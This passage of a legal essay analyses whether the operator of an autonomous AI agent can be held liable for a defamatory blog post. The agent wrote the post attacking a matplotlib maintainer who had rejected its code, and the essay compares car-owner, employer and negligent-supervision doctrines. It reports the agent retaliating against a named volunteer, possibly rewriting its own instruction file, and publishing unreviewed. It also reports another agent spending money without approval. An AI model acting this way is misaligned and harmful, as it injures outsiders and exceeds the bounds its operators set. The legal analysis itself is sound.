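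## Vehicles: liability of owners who let others drive

Shambaugh would struggle to prove that the operator knew, when setting up the agent, that it was unfit to publish. Some American states don't require that kind of proof from victims of car accidents. They make a car's owner liable when someone borrows it with permission and drives carelessly, even if the owner had every reason to trust the driver. Elsewhere, an owner is normally liable for someone else's bad driving only if the driver was the owner's employee or agent, or if lending the car was itself careless.

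### Florida's dangerous instrumentality doctrine

Florida's rule comes from *S. Cotton Oil Co. v. Anderson*, a 1920 decision of the Supreme Court of Florida. The company's cashier, Barrow, took a company car into Pensacola every day to do the banking and have lunch. The local manager knew that Barrow also often used it to drive a young woman to work. One day Barrow was driving the car on an errand for her when he hit Louis Anderson, who was riding a motorcycle. A jury awarded Anderson $7,500.

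The company argued that it owed nothing because Barrow was not doing its work at the time. The court held that a car on a public road is a dangerous instrumentality, and that an owner who entrusts one to somebody else is liable for that person's negligence. Barrow had authority to use the car, so it did not matter whose errand he was on.

Judges had already applied similar rules to fire, poisons, loaded guns and locomotives. The court admitted that a car in a garage is "almost as harmless as canary birds", but thought the death figures showed that cars in use were dangerous. Huddy, a treatise writer, had denied that cars were dangerous, citing coroners' records from 1905 in which cars caused five of 3,482 deaths in Chicago. By 1919 cars were killing 420 people a year in Cook County, which includes Chicago. The court noted that Huddy's later editions kept his conclusion but omitted the figures.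 Two judges dissented, partly because they thought such a rule should come from the legislature.

*The Dangerous Instrumentality Doctrine* (1952), a note in the Florida Law Review, found that only Florida's courts had applied the doctrine to cars. They later extended it to golf carts and, in the Florida Supreme Court's decision in *Rippy v. Shepard*, to farm tractors.

In Florida, an owner who lets someone use a car is liable for almost anything that person does with it, unless the use is close to theft. In *Susco Car Rental v. Leonard* (1959), the rental company was liable even though its customer had broken the rental contract by letting someone else drive.

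### Consent statutes and the family purpose doctrine

New York's legislature changed the law in 1924 because people injured by a borrowed car could often sue only the driver. The current statute, New York State Senate's *Negligence in use or operation of vehicle attributable to owner*, makes owners liable when anyone driving with their "permission, express or implied" negligently injures people or damages property. It does not cap the owner's liability.

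New York courts also presume that the driver had the owner's permission. New York Appellate Digest (2017) summarises a case in which someone drove a vehicle through a house and did nearly $190,000 of damage. An owner cannot defeat the presumption just by denying permission, even if no witness contradicts the denial. An owner who can prove that the driver broke a clear limit on the use of the vehicle has a better chance.

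California's statute uses the same words about permission, but its courts release the owner if the driver substantially exceeded a limit on time, place or purpose. Taking a car borrowed for an hour's shopping to Nevada for the weekend would probably qualify, but a short detour would not. The owner's liability is also capped at small amounts, which date from 1967 and are listed in Counsel Stack's *California § 17151*. FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code* adds that the owner does not pay punitive damages meant for the driver.

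Courts in several other states, including Georgia and Tennessee, developed the family purpose doctrine. Under it, someone who keeps a car for the household's use and lets a family member drive it is liable for that person's negligent driving. Judges stretched the rules on employers' liability for their employees to reach this result, since a teenager who caused a crash could seldom pay for it. The owner's consent covers ordinary family uses, including a teenager's own evening out, but not a trip the parent had forbidden.

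| Rule | Most the owner can owe | If the driver exceeds the permission |
|---|---|---|
| Florida doctrine | For an individual who lends a car, $100,000 per injured person, $300,000 per accident and $50,000 for property, plus up to $500,000 in economic losses if the driver is underinsured | Owner still liable, unless the driver in effect stole the car |
| New York statute | No limit | Owner liable unless there is substantial evidence of no permission |
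| California statute | $15,000 per injured person, $30,000 per accident and $5,000 for property | Owner not liable after a substantial departure |
| Family purpose doctrine | Usually no special limit | Owner not liable for a forbidden trip |

The family purpose doctrine would fit a parent who pays for an AI agent that the whole household uses, if a teenager then used it to defame or harass a classmate. It would be of little use against a hobbyist who runs an agent alone.

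### Rental companies and the Graves Amendment

Owner liability was expensive for rental and leasing companies, which own thousands of cars that other people drive. By 2005 it applied to them in 14 jurisdictions, according to Sharon, Elwood and Franze (2025) in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, a brief for a rental firm. They cite an estimate that it cost leasing companies in New York more than $1 billion between 1997 and 2003, and report that some carmakers stopped leasing there.

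Congress responded with the Graves Amendment, now the U.S. Code section *Rented or leased motor vehicle safety and responsibility*. A company in the business of renting or leasing vehicles is not liable "by reason of being the owner" for harm during the rental, unless the company itself was negligent or committed a crime. It remains liable for renting out a vehicle with bad brakes or renting to someone visibly drunk.

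Supporters thought it unfair to punish an owner who had done nothing wrong. Congressman Jerrold Nadler objected that victims of uninsured renters would get nothing. Later testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee added that states had kept owner liability to give rental companies a reason to care about safety.

The amendment leaves state insurance requirements in place, but courts disagree about how much state law this preserves. Nevada makes a rental company liable for a customer's accident unless the company provides a minimum amount of insurance. The state's supreme court upheld a judgment against a Budget franchise under that law in 2024, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal (SCOTUSblog, *Malco Enterprises of Nevada, Inc. v. Woldeyohannes*, 2025).

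A company that sells access to a language model is somewhat like a car rental company. Each owns what it supplies, charges for its use and lets the customer decide what to do with it. But the Graves Amendment covers only motor vehicles, and no state currently makes model providers liable merely because they own the model. If a legislature did so, providers would probably ask for similar protection.

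Providers would have a weaker case for a shield than Budget does. A rented car goes where the customer steers it, whereas the model composes the accusation. If a model tends to invent facts about people, that is more like faulty steering than bad driving. A provider also handles every request and can cut a customer off at once, while a rental company cannot normally stop a car mid-journey. This control is less effective when an operator divides the work among several providers, as the matplotlib operator did. But a rental customer has shown a driving licence, while a provider's customer may be anonymous to everyone except the provider. In that case, a shield for providers would leave victims in the position that worried Nadler.

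California's new rule for car-sharing platforms, through which private owners rent out their cars, may be a better model. Platforms such as Turo used to assume the owner's liability without a cap. Turo told legislators that it had paid over $4 million since 2020 to settle such claims, according to the California Assembly Committee on Insurance's *AB 2361* (2026). Under the law California enacted in September, the platform's agreement can set the amount of liability it assumes, but not below $250,000 for one injured person, $500,000 for everyone injured and $100,000 for property (CalMatters, *AB 2361*, 2026).

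Platforms must also keep electronic records of each trip. If people dispute who controlled the car, the platform takes on the claim and later collects from the owner's insurer if the owner turns out to have been in control. A company that hosts AI agents could do the same when nobody can tell whether the operator or the agent wrote a post, so that the victim would not have to establish who wrote it before being paid.

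### Registration, licences and insurance

Owner liability is useful on the road because a victim can usually find the owner. The Florida judges described a 1917 state law that required owners to register their name, address and the car's factory number, and to display two number plates. They quoted a New York court as saying that such rules exist "to enable identification of the persons responsible in case of accident".

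The account name crabby-rathbun identified the agent that had attacked Shambaugh, much as a number plate identifies a car, but there was no register for looking up the agent's operator. The operator also did not need a licence or have to pass a test before letting the agent deal with strangers.

Insurance matters just as much. New York requires an owner's policy to cover liability under the consent statute, so an insurer normally pays at least part of the damages. California requires most drivers to carry $30,000 of cover for injury to one person, twice the owner's cap. AI agents have no general insurance requirement of this kind, though *Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) proposes one for certain uses of AI.

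Private rules are a poor substitute for registration and insurance. A reader of Shambaugh's blog suggested that projects charge agents the equivalent of $100 in Bitcoin for each submission. The fee might deter careless operators, but it would not identify them or compensate anyone they harmed. Without registration and insurance, owner liability for agents would mostly affect companies, which are easy to find, and miss hobbyists like the operator in this case.

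### Britain's insurance scheme for self-driving cars

Britain has a separate rule for cars that drive themselves. Under section 2 of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer must compensate people for death, injury and most property damage if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless. Section 5 lets the insurer recover the money from whoever was legally responsible, such as the manufacturer.

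The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 keeps this arrangement but changes which vehicles qualify. The 2018 Act relied on a list kept by the government, whereas the 2024 Act requires a vehicle to be authorised after meeting a safety test. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to implement the 2024 Act fully in the second half of 2027.

The person in the driving seat may look away while the car drives itself. Under the 2024 Act, this "user-in-charge" generally commits no offence through the way the car drives itself, but must take over when it signals them to. The 2018 Act lets an inattentive occupant claim for their own injuries, unless the accident was wholly due to their negligence in switching on self-driving when it was not appropriate.

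The car's user can look away because a regulator has approved the car for that purpose and a named company has accepted responsibility for how it drives. An AI agent's operator might ask for the same treatment because agents are meant to work unattended, but nobody had approved MJ Rathbun to deal with the public unsupervised. Its operator was more like a driver who switches on ordinary cruise control and stops watching the road.

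For journeys with no user-in-charge, the 2024 Act requires a licensed operator who is responsible for monitoring the journey to detect problems and respond to them. This operator is much closer than a user-in-charge to the position of someone who runs an AI agent remotely.

Under the British scheme, if the insured person alters the software in a way the policy prohibits and the change causes an accident, the insurer must still pay an injured stranger but can recover the money from the insured person. An insurer of AI agents could apply the same rule to an operator who rewrites an agent's personality file in a prohibited way. It would need a different rule for an agent that rewrites the file by itself, as MJ Rathbun may have done.

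### Permission to blog and the attack on Shambaugh

A consent rule for AI agents would make the operator liable for careless publication by an agent that had permission to use the operator's accounts. Shambaugh would not have to prove what the operator knew about the agent's tendencies.

Under a rule like Florida's, the maintainer would probably win on consent. The operator gave the agent continuing control of the blog, so using it to attack him would not end the permission, just as Barrow's errand did not. *Machines Without Principals*, a law review article, suggests that a machine that defies its instructions may no longer be anyone's legal agent. That could defeat a claim based on employment, but a Florida car owner is liable even when the driver disobeys instructions.

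If a court adopted New York's presumption, the operator's statement "I did not instruct it to attack your GH profile" would not be enough to rebut it, since it comes from the person who would have to pay. The statement is also beside the point, because a car's owner who permits the driving can be liable for a collision without having ordered it, and this operator had told the agent to respond how it wanted.

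California's approach gives the operator a better argument. The agent's job was to fix scientific software and blog about it, and researching a volunteer's life to attack his motives was arguably a different purpose. However, the operator had asked for posts documenting the agent's engagement on GitHub, and the article was about a rejected contribution there. I doubt a court would call that a substantial departure, although it might if the article had been about a maintainer's divorce.

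The line in SOUL.md against being "an asshole" would not help the operator much, because it limits how the agent should behave, not what it may use the blog for. An owner who tells a friend not to speed has still lent the car when the friend speeds. If an outsider hijacked the agent, that would resemble theft, and the operator might be liable only for poor security.

Consent statutes also require the injury to come from using the car. In *Levitt v. Peluso*, as summarized by Quimbee, a passenger threw an egg from a moving car and hit a pedestrian in the eye. The pedestrian sued the driver's father, who owned the car, but throwing eggs is not a normal use of a car. A claim over the article would avoid this difficulty because publishing articles is a normal use of a blog.

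The requirement that the driver be careless is harder to meet, for the same reason that an agent is hard to treat as the unfit user in an entrustment claim. A legislature could adopt the same solution and judge the agent's conduct as if it were a person's. Inventing details about a named volunteer would easily count as careless.

### Does owner liability depend on cars being deadly?

A critic could reply that states accepted this rule because cars kill people, and that damage to a reputation does not justify it. The Florida decision supports this objection. Its judges relied on mortality figures and quoted an earlier ruling that an owner is not liable merely for handing a servant an axe or a scythe. They asked whether a thing is likely to cause serious injury in its customary use. Cars met that test by 1920, but a blog does not. Publicly recorded attacks by AI agents are also still much closer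 in number to Huddy's five deaths than to the 420 that followed.

The New York and California statutes have a broader purpose than compensating for death and injury, since both also make owners pay for damaged property. New York's legislature was concerned about victims who could recover only from the driver. That concern is stronger when an AI agent causes the harm, because the agent owns nothing.

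But compensation alone cannot justify the rule, because people who lend laptops or cameras are not liable for what borrowers do with them. A consent rule for false articles would also conflict with *Gertz*, as strict liability based on the animal rules would, so it would suit a flood of emails better. Even there, the dissenting judges in Florida were probably right that a legislature should decide, since only a legislature can also set a cap and create the register and insurance that the rule needs.

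## Employees: liability for acts within the job and for poor supervision

It would probably take new legislation to make operators pay for their agents' careless posts, as some states make car owners pay for borrowers' careless driving. But courts developed employers' liability themselves, and they have long applied it to what employees say as well as to the collisions they cause. If a court treated MJ Rathbun as the operator's employee, Shambaugh would not have to prove that the operator had done anything wrong.

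### What makes an employer liable

Section 7.07 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a 2006 summary of American law on people who act for others, makes employers liable for torts that employees commit within the scope of employment. Lawyers call this rule *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". The claimant must first prove that the employee committed a tort. If a bakery's driver was driving carefully when a cyclist swerved into the van, the driver committed no tort, so the bakery owes nothing.

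The claimant must also show that the driver was an employee, which under section 7.07 means that the bakery controlled, or had the right to control, "the manner and means" of his work. An unpaid volunteer can meet this definition.

An independent contractor promises a result and decides how to achieve it. If the bakery hires a plumber who carelessly floods the shop next door, the neighbour can normally sue only the plumber. To tell contractors from employees, courts ask who controls the details of the work, who supplies the tools, how long the job lasts, and whether the worker has a separate trade. A client who picks an obviously incompetent plumber can still be liable for that choice.

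Finally, the tort must fall within the scope of employment. This covers assigned work and other conduct under the employer's control, but not an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve the employer in any way. The bakery is still liable if its driver hits someone on a short detour to buy coffee, but not if he hits someone while taking the van to the seaside for the day. Lawyers call such a trip a frolic, because an English judge in 1834 described a servant as being "on a frolic of his own".

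An employer can be liable for an act it has forbidden if the act was still part of the employee's job. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus* (1862), a bus company was liable when a driver obstructed a rival bus against its orders, because he was competing for passengers on its behalf. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), by contrast, the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket was not vicariously liable when an auditor put the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues online, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta against it.

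### Employers have paid for defamation and harassment

In *Cantrell v. Forest City Publishing* (1974), a reporter for a Cleveland newspaper visited the family of a man who had died in a bridge collapse. The man's widow, Margaret Cantrell, was out, but the article described her expression and her refusal to discuss the disaster. The US Supreme Court upheld a verdict against both the reporter and the newspaper's publisher. There was no evidence that the publisher knew of the falsehoods, but it was liable because the reporter knew of them and had written the article as part of his job.

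Cantrell sued for "false light", a privacy tort close to defamation, and had to prove knowing or reckless falsehood, as in *Sullivan*. The older Restatement (Second) of Agency applies the same principle to defamation in section 247. The publisher in *Cantrell* was responsible for the reporter's state of mind as well as his words. A rule like that would greatly help the victim of an operator who never read the article.

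In *Majrowski v Guy's and St Thomas's NHS Trust* (2006), the House of Lords held unanimously that an employer can be vicariously liable under England's Protection from Harassment Act. William Majrowski, a hospital trust employee, said that his manager had bullied him, criticised him excessively and set him impossible targets. He sued the trust without alleging that it had been careless. Lord Nicholls reasoned that employers are vicariously liable for their employees' breaches of statutory duties, as they are for other torts, unless the statute indicates otherwise. The decision let Majrowski's claim go to trial but did not decide whether the manager had harassed him.

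An employer can also be liable when an employee acts with apparent authority. Apparent authority exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone may act for a principal (the person or organization being represented), and the belief traces back to something the principal said or did. Under section 7.08 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the principal can be liable for defamation committed with apparent authority. Suppose the bakery privately tells its press officer not to discuss a rival, but she uses the official account to accuse that rival of poisoning customers. Readers would reasonably assume that she was speaking for the bakery.

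Apparent authority would not help Shambaugh much. The operator was anonymous and had told nobody that the agent spoke for them, so readers could not have formed a belief about the operator's consent. The argument would be much stronger against a company whose agent posts from the company's verified account.

### The agent is not a person who can commit a wrong

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce rejects vicarious liability for the acts of an AI. According to Mishcon de Reya, this is because a party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable, and an AI is not a legal person.

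American law currently takes much the same position. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes a comment in the Restatement (Third) of Agency that computer programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". The comment also says that a program cannot be a principal or an agent under the common law. It qualifies its position with the words "at present", which Kolt reads as leaving room for change. Kolt adds that the Restatement cites only one article in support and ignores earlier scholarship that disagreed.

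Consent is also a difficulty. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) describes agency as a consensual relationship in which one person acts subject to another's right of control. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, argue that agents built on language models cannot give the necessary consent. The objection seems less serious when the claimant is a stranger. Consent matters a great deal when a principal and an agent dispute what they owe each other, but Shambaugh's injury would be the same whether or not the agent had agreed to its job.

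The lack of a human employee is a bigger problem for proving fault. The publisher in *Cantrell* was liable because its reporter knew he was making things up. When an AI agent invents a detail, there may be nobody whose knowledge a court can attribute to the operator. A judge who treated the agent as an employee would still have to decide whether its output can count as a knowing, reckless or careless falsehood.

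The taskforce recognises an exception for non-delegable duties, such as an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work, which a person can't escape by giving the work to someone else. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) describes another example from the taskforce's statement, in which a hospital trust uses another company's diagnostic tool. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust can't avoid liability by blaming the developer, because diagnosis is part of the care it has undertaken to provide. According to Mishcon de Reya, the party that owes such a duty is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI.

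These duties arise from particular relationships, so they would not help a stranger like Shambaugh, but they might help an employee. If a company's scheduling agent sent a warehouse worker abusive messages every night and made her ill, she could argue that the company had failed to provide a safe system of work.

### Lior and Huberman would extend the doctrine

Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, accepts that AI has no legal responsibility but thinks the human principal should still be liable under *respondeat superior*. She compares AI to a human agent who is judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay damages. A victim gets nothing from either and so needs to recover from the principal. The principal can also take precautions, buy insurance and decide how much to use the AI, whereas the victim usually can't prevent the harm.

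Lior borrows Balkin's example of the golem, a clay figure in Jewish folklore that a rabbi brings to life. Nobody would sue the golem, so the rabbi pays. She argues that comparing AI to products, animals or slaves always leads to the same arrangement of a principal, an agent and a victim.

This is a good argument for making somebody pay, but it does not quite answer the taskforce. A court can find a penniless employee liable for a tort even if the claimant never collects, whereas the golem cannot commit a tort at all. Lior would therefore have courts create a new form of strict liability modelled on vicarious liability. *Gertz* would still require some fault for false statements on matters of public concern.

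*A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* (Huberman, 2021) addresses the missing tort more directly and proposes classifying autonomous machines as "pure legal agents without legal personhood". They could not own property or be sued, but courts could judge their conduct tortious and hold the people who deployed them liable for harm in the course of deployment. Huberman would judge that conduct by adopting an "intentional stance", interpreting a machine's behaviour as if the machine had aims and beliefs.

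Huberman's reason is that a self-modifying machine can cause harm that nobody foresaw and that no careless human act explains. Ordinary tort law would then treat the harm like a natural event and leave an innocent victim to bear the loss. Huberman does not think strict liability for dangerous activities solves this, because some machines, such as self-driving cars, may be safer than the people they replace.

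An intentional stance would suit the matplotlib article unusually well because a court could easily describe the agent's purpose from its own account, which has a "Counterattack" heading and a plan to see whether Shambaugh "doubles down". But Huberman wrote about machines that physically injure people or damage property. A court that extended the theory to defamation would also have to decide whether fault attributed to software satisfies the First Amendment, which *Cantrell* does not resolve because the reporter in that case was human.

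It may also be unclear who the principal is. *AI Agents are not ready* objects that trainers, hosts, application developers and users all influence an agent's behaviour, whereas agency law assumes one principal and one agent. It also argues that liability cannot deter an AI agent. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, agrees that existing agency law lacks adequate tools for "shadow principals", but would adapt the law instead of abandoning it. The deterrence objection is weaker, because vicarious liability already aims to influence the employer. The objection about multiple principals is stronger, though in the matplotlib case one person chose the task, supplied the accounts and could switch the agent off.

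### Kolt and Herbosch rely on the operator's own conduct

Kolt uses agency law to identify the problems that arise when one party acts for another, but he does not propose applying it directly to AI. He warns that a simple application would reward operators for giving up control. He would instead allocate liability by asking who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. The matplotlib operator was well placed to prevent the harm, since they could edit the instructions or require approval of each post, but nobody knows whether they could pay for it.

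In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) calls discussion of vicarious liability for AI agents "misplaced". Herbosch argues that AI agents are tools under current law, and that the people who deploy them are liable only for their own negligence. They can be negligent by choosing an unsuitable agent, supervising it badly or continuing to rely on it when they should have stopped. Herbosch would expect more care from people who understand an agent's limitations, and in some cases the standard would approach strict liability.

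Kolt doubts that limiting liability to foreseeable harm suits agents whose behaviour is so hard to predict. Herbosch replies that only the category of harm has to be foreseeable, and that current systems perform specific tasks with obvious ways to go wrong. That description already fits general-purpose programs such as OpenClaw poorly, because their users give them open-ended goals. But Herbosch's reply still works for an agent with a blog. Nobody could have predicted the details of the article about Shambaugh, but a false statement about someone is an obvious risk of letting a language model publish posts about its dealings with people without anyone reading them first.

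### Contractors and frolics in Yao's framework

Yiheng Yao's *Acting with AI* makes the most detailed attempt to fit AI agents into the law on employees and contractors. It proposes that courts use the agent's logs to classify the step that caused harm. A court would check whether a human set an overall goal, whether a chain of sub-goals or tool calls connects that goal to the harmful step, and whether the step was within the agent's permissions. It would also check whether the agent crossed a high-risk boundary, for instance by affecting an outsider, without asking for confirmation.

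If the agent took the step as a means to the human's goal, Yao compares the human to the client of an independent contractor. His example is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman chose the goal but not the means, so Yao would not automatically hold him responsible. Liability may instead fall on whoever built or deployed the agent without a spending limit or an approval requirement.

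If the agent has replaced the user's goal with one of its own, Yao treats it as being on a frolic. The user's vicarious liability then ends, and the developer becomes strictly liable for a defective product. Yao would apply this to a companion chatbot that drifts into encouraging self-harm without the user asking for it.

The agent looks much more like a poorly supervised employee than an independent contractor. Employment depends on the right to control how the work is done, even if the employer never uses that right. The matplotlib operator could change the agent's instructions in ordinary English, tell it how to answer a particular comment or shut it down. The operator also supplied its accounts and computer, and the agent had no trade or clients of its own.

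The law can usually excuse a plumber's client because the plumber is liable, often carries insurance and can lose business over bad work. None of this is true of an AI agent. Excusing the operator would leave only the developers to sue, and Yao's claim against them is difficult because product liability normally covers injury to people and damage to property, not reputation. Strict liability for the article would also conflict with *Gertz*.

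The frolic comparison is weaker still. A driver on a frolic acts for private reasons, as did the auditor with a grudge against the supermarket. MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh arose only from his rejection of work the operator had told it to do. The attack was a blog post about that work, with a comment urging the project to change course. It resembles the bus driver's misconduct in *Limpus*, and the rule against being "an asshole" resembles the bus company's ban on obstructing rivals.

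An agent could still depart completely from its job. If it stopped fixing software and began writing about a local election because of something it had read, the operator could reasonably say that the posts did not serve any of the operator's purposes. But California would limit that argument. Yao notes that AB 316, a state law approved in October 2025, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a standalone defence.

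Developers may also be liable in England. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the taskforce's view that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. That greater likelihood does not excuse a careless operator, whereas a finding of frolic would.

### Does Yao's result in the matplotlib case follow?

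Yao divides the matplotlib case into stages. When the operator set the agent to work, the relationship resembled that between a client and a contractor. When the agent turned a rejection into a personal attack, it moved towards a frolic. When it published without review, the issue became missing safeguards. Yao concludes that the operator's liability depends on the freedom they knowingly gave the agent and any warnings they disregarded. The developer or deployer may bear primary liability if the system let the agent publish harmful content without permission controls or review.

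This result is sensible, but only part of it follows from the framework. Under the contractor comparison, an operator who grants more autonomy exercises less control and should be less likely to be liable. Yet Yao's conclusion appears to count a knowing grant of autonomy against the operator. That makes sense only if the operator was negligent, and negligence does not depend on whether the agent resembles an employee or a contractor. Elsewhere, Yao's framework does allow liability for negligent monitoring, and it accepts that a user who knowingly relaxes control may bear more of the fault.

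The suggestion of a frolic is harder to reconcile with Yao's own test, under which an unauthorised means to the operator's goal is not a frolic, however harmful it is. The logs would probably show a chain from the operator's goal of contributing code, through the rejection, to the article and the comment linking to it. A court could find a frolic only if it concluded that the agent had stopped trying to get its code accepted and was pursuing revenge as an end in itself.

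The framework is also hard to apply when it assigns liability to the "deployer". OpenClaw's users can run the program on their own machines and decide what it may do, so the matplotlib operator was arguably both user and deployer. If so, the operator shared responsibility for the missing safeguards with OpenClaw's developer.

### Negligent hiring, supervision and retention

An employer can also be directly liable for its own carelessness in managing people. Hiring a driver without checking his licence may be negligent hiring, ignoring reports that he speeds may be negligent supervision, and keeping him on after a conviction for drunk driving may be negligent retention. Section 7.05(1) of the Restatement (Third) of Agency covers all three, as well as careless training. The claimant must show that the employer's carelessness led to the injury, but doesn't have to show that the driver was acting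 within the scope of employment.

These duties have close equivalents for an AI agent. An operator hires the agent by choosing the model and the agent software, trains it by writing the instruction file, supervises it partly by reading what it writes, and retains it by letting it run after a warning. Gabison and Xian add that an agent may assign work to other agents. They think the principal's choice of the original agent would fall under negligent selection, and that agent's later choices under negligent supervision.

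Direct liability avoids most of the difficulty over legal personality because the wrong is the operator's own. But some courts also require the employee to have committed a tort. In *Schoff v. Combined Insurance* (1999), the Iowa Supreme Court rejected a claim for negligent supervision because the employee's conduct was not actionable. Such a court could ask whether the agent's conduct would be a tort if a person had done it, as it could for negligent entrustment, or it could apply ordinary negligence instead.

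An operator might also argue that the agent's independent decision broke the chain of causation between poor supervision and the article. Mandagere reports that the UK taskforce compares an autonomous AI to a child. A child's limited autonomy usually does not break the chain, even when the child acts deliberately. A parent who leaves a loaded gun in a playroom can't escape liability by pointing out that the child chose to pull the trigger.

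The standard of supervision would depend on the work. Herbosch describes several levels, from checking every output, through checking only the notable ones, to reviewing an agent's general performance. As in other negligence cases, the *Carroll Towing* formula limits how much checking is required. Reading a public blog after the agent has posted is close to the loosest level. That may be enough for notes about software bugs, but an accusation against a named person is a notable output that somebody should check before the agent posts it.

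Negligent supervision is therefore a better basis than vicarious liability for a claim over the original article. The claim would still have to satisfy defamation law, as a negligent entrustment claim would. Negligent supervision also adds little to ordinary negligence except a familiar list of the duties an operator may have neglected.

### Ratification and retention after the attack

Negligent retention and ratification both concern the six days after the attack, but they cover different harm. Negligent retention makes an employer liable only for harm that follows the decision to keep the employee. Under section 4.01 of the Restatement, a person who ratifies an earlier act accepts it as if they had authorised it in advance. If the operator ratified the attack, Shambaugh could therefore claim for damage from 11 February onwards. Without ratification, what the operator learned later could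 not support a claim going back that far.

Ratification requires consent, expressed or reasonably inferred from conduct, and normally knowledge of the important facts. If the bakery's manager read the press officer's false accusation the next morning and wrote back, "Great post, leave it up," the bakery would have ratified it. Silence can be enough if a person who objected would be expected to speak. California courts, for example, treat failure to discipline or dismiss an employee as possible evidence of ratification.

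The operator apparently left the article online and let the agent continue, which suggests acceptance. But the operator's remark "you should act more professional" sounds like criticism, and the operator later denied ordering the attack and offered a conditional apology. A court seems unlikely to find ratification without a message approving the article, or proof that the operator read it and wanted to keep it up.

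The agent's lack of legal personality is a problem here too, because the Restatement describes ratification as accepting an act done by another on one's behalf. A judge could get around this by treating a knowing decision to adopt the article as the operator's own publication, but the question of fault would remain. An operator who approved the article on 13 February, after reading Shambaugh's rebuttal, would have been on notice that the article might be false, but that would not show they had been careless about its truth two days earlier.

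A negligent retention claim fits the known facts better. An employer who learns that a new press officer has publicly attacked a stranger would normally suspend her access to the company's accounts while investigating. The operator mildly reprimanded the agent and left it with the same accounts. But Shambaugh could recover only for the further damage from the days that followed, as with a claim over continued permission to use the accounts.

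### What tribunals have attributed to businesses

Neither of two well-known decisions involving AI and businesses treated software as an employee, though both may look like cases of vicarious liability. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. It replied that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. The chatbot linked to a page with Air Canada's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

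Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. It awarded C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees.

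The airline was therefore liable for its own carelessness in giving a customer false information. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*, the UK taskforce takes the similar view that a business cannot avoid responsibility just because a chatbot produced the falsehood. *Moffatt* would be harder to apply to the matplotlib article. The airline owed its customer a duty of care and he relied on what it told him, but the operator had no dealings with Shambaugh, who did not rely on the article.

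*Mobley v. Workday* concerns a software company that screens job applicants for employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In July 2024, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, allowed him to pursue discrimination claims against Workday on the theory that the company acted as the employers' agent.

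The "agent" in that ruling was Workday, a company with legal personality. Federal discrimination statutes define an employer to include its agents, and Lin reasoned that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting or advancing applicants. She refused to draw "an artificial distinction between software decisionmakers and human decisionmakers", but this did not make the software itself anyone's agent. Lin did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

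*Mobley* could help victims sue a company that runs AI agents for other businesses. Suppose a reputation-management firm uses AI agents to answer a restaurant's critics, and one of the agents calls a reviewer a blackmailer. The firm is a legal person that can commit torts, so a court could ask whether the firm was the restaurant's legal agent and whether the reply fell within the firm's authority. Neither *Mobley* nor *Moffatt* gives victims a similar basis for suing a hobbyist who runs an AI agent alone.

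### Companies and hobbyists as operators

The personhood problem matters much less for companies because they usually act through human employees. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* explains that an employer can be vicariously liable if an employee uses AI negligently in the course of their work. If a marketing assistant carelessly lets an agent publish a false accusation, the assistant is the wrongdoer and the company is liable for the assistant's conduct, so a court does not have to decide whether the agent was also an employee.

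| Basis for liability | Company whose staff run an agent | Hobbyist who runs an agent alone |
|---|---|---|
| Vicarious liability for a person | Likely if an employee was careless at work | No employee to answer for |
| Vicarious liability for the agent | Not under current law | Not under current law |
| Apparent authority | Strongest where staff publish the agent's work as the company's | Weak if readers do not know who the operator is |
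| Non-delegable duty | Possible towards employees, patients and others in its care | Unlikely |
| Own negligence | Poor choice, training, supervision or retention | The same duties, judged by the hobbyist's circumstances |

A company might still escape liability if none of its employees was careless. They might have tested the agent, restricted its permissions and reviewed a sensible sample of its posts before it defamed someone in a way they had no reason to expect. If a human press officer had carelessly published the same accusation, the company would normally be liable however well it had supervised her. Replacing her with an agent would therefore reduce the company's liability, a result that Ayres and Balkin want the law to avoid. Huberman's proposal is strongest here, because the company chose to have the work done and would have been liable if a person had done it.

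The case for extending vicarious liability to hobbyists is weaker because a company can spread the cost of occasional mistakes across its customers, while a hobbyist may face a ruinous claim over an experiment. Earning no money from their agents doesn't weaken the case, since Section 7.07 covers unpaid work and someone who employs a nanny can be vicariously liable without running a business. In negligence cases, courts can take some account of a hobbyist's inability to spread costs by asking what precautions were reasonable for one person with one agent.

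## Identifying the operator, dividing the loss and collecting damages

Even if a court found that MJ Rathbun's operator had supervised the agent carelessly, Shambaugh would still have to identify the operator, who came forward anonymously. He would also have to show how much of the loss the operator owes, because several companies contributed to what the agent did. The operator might then be unable to pay that share.

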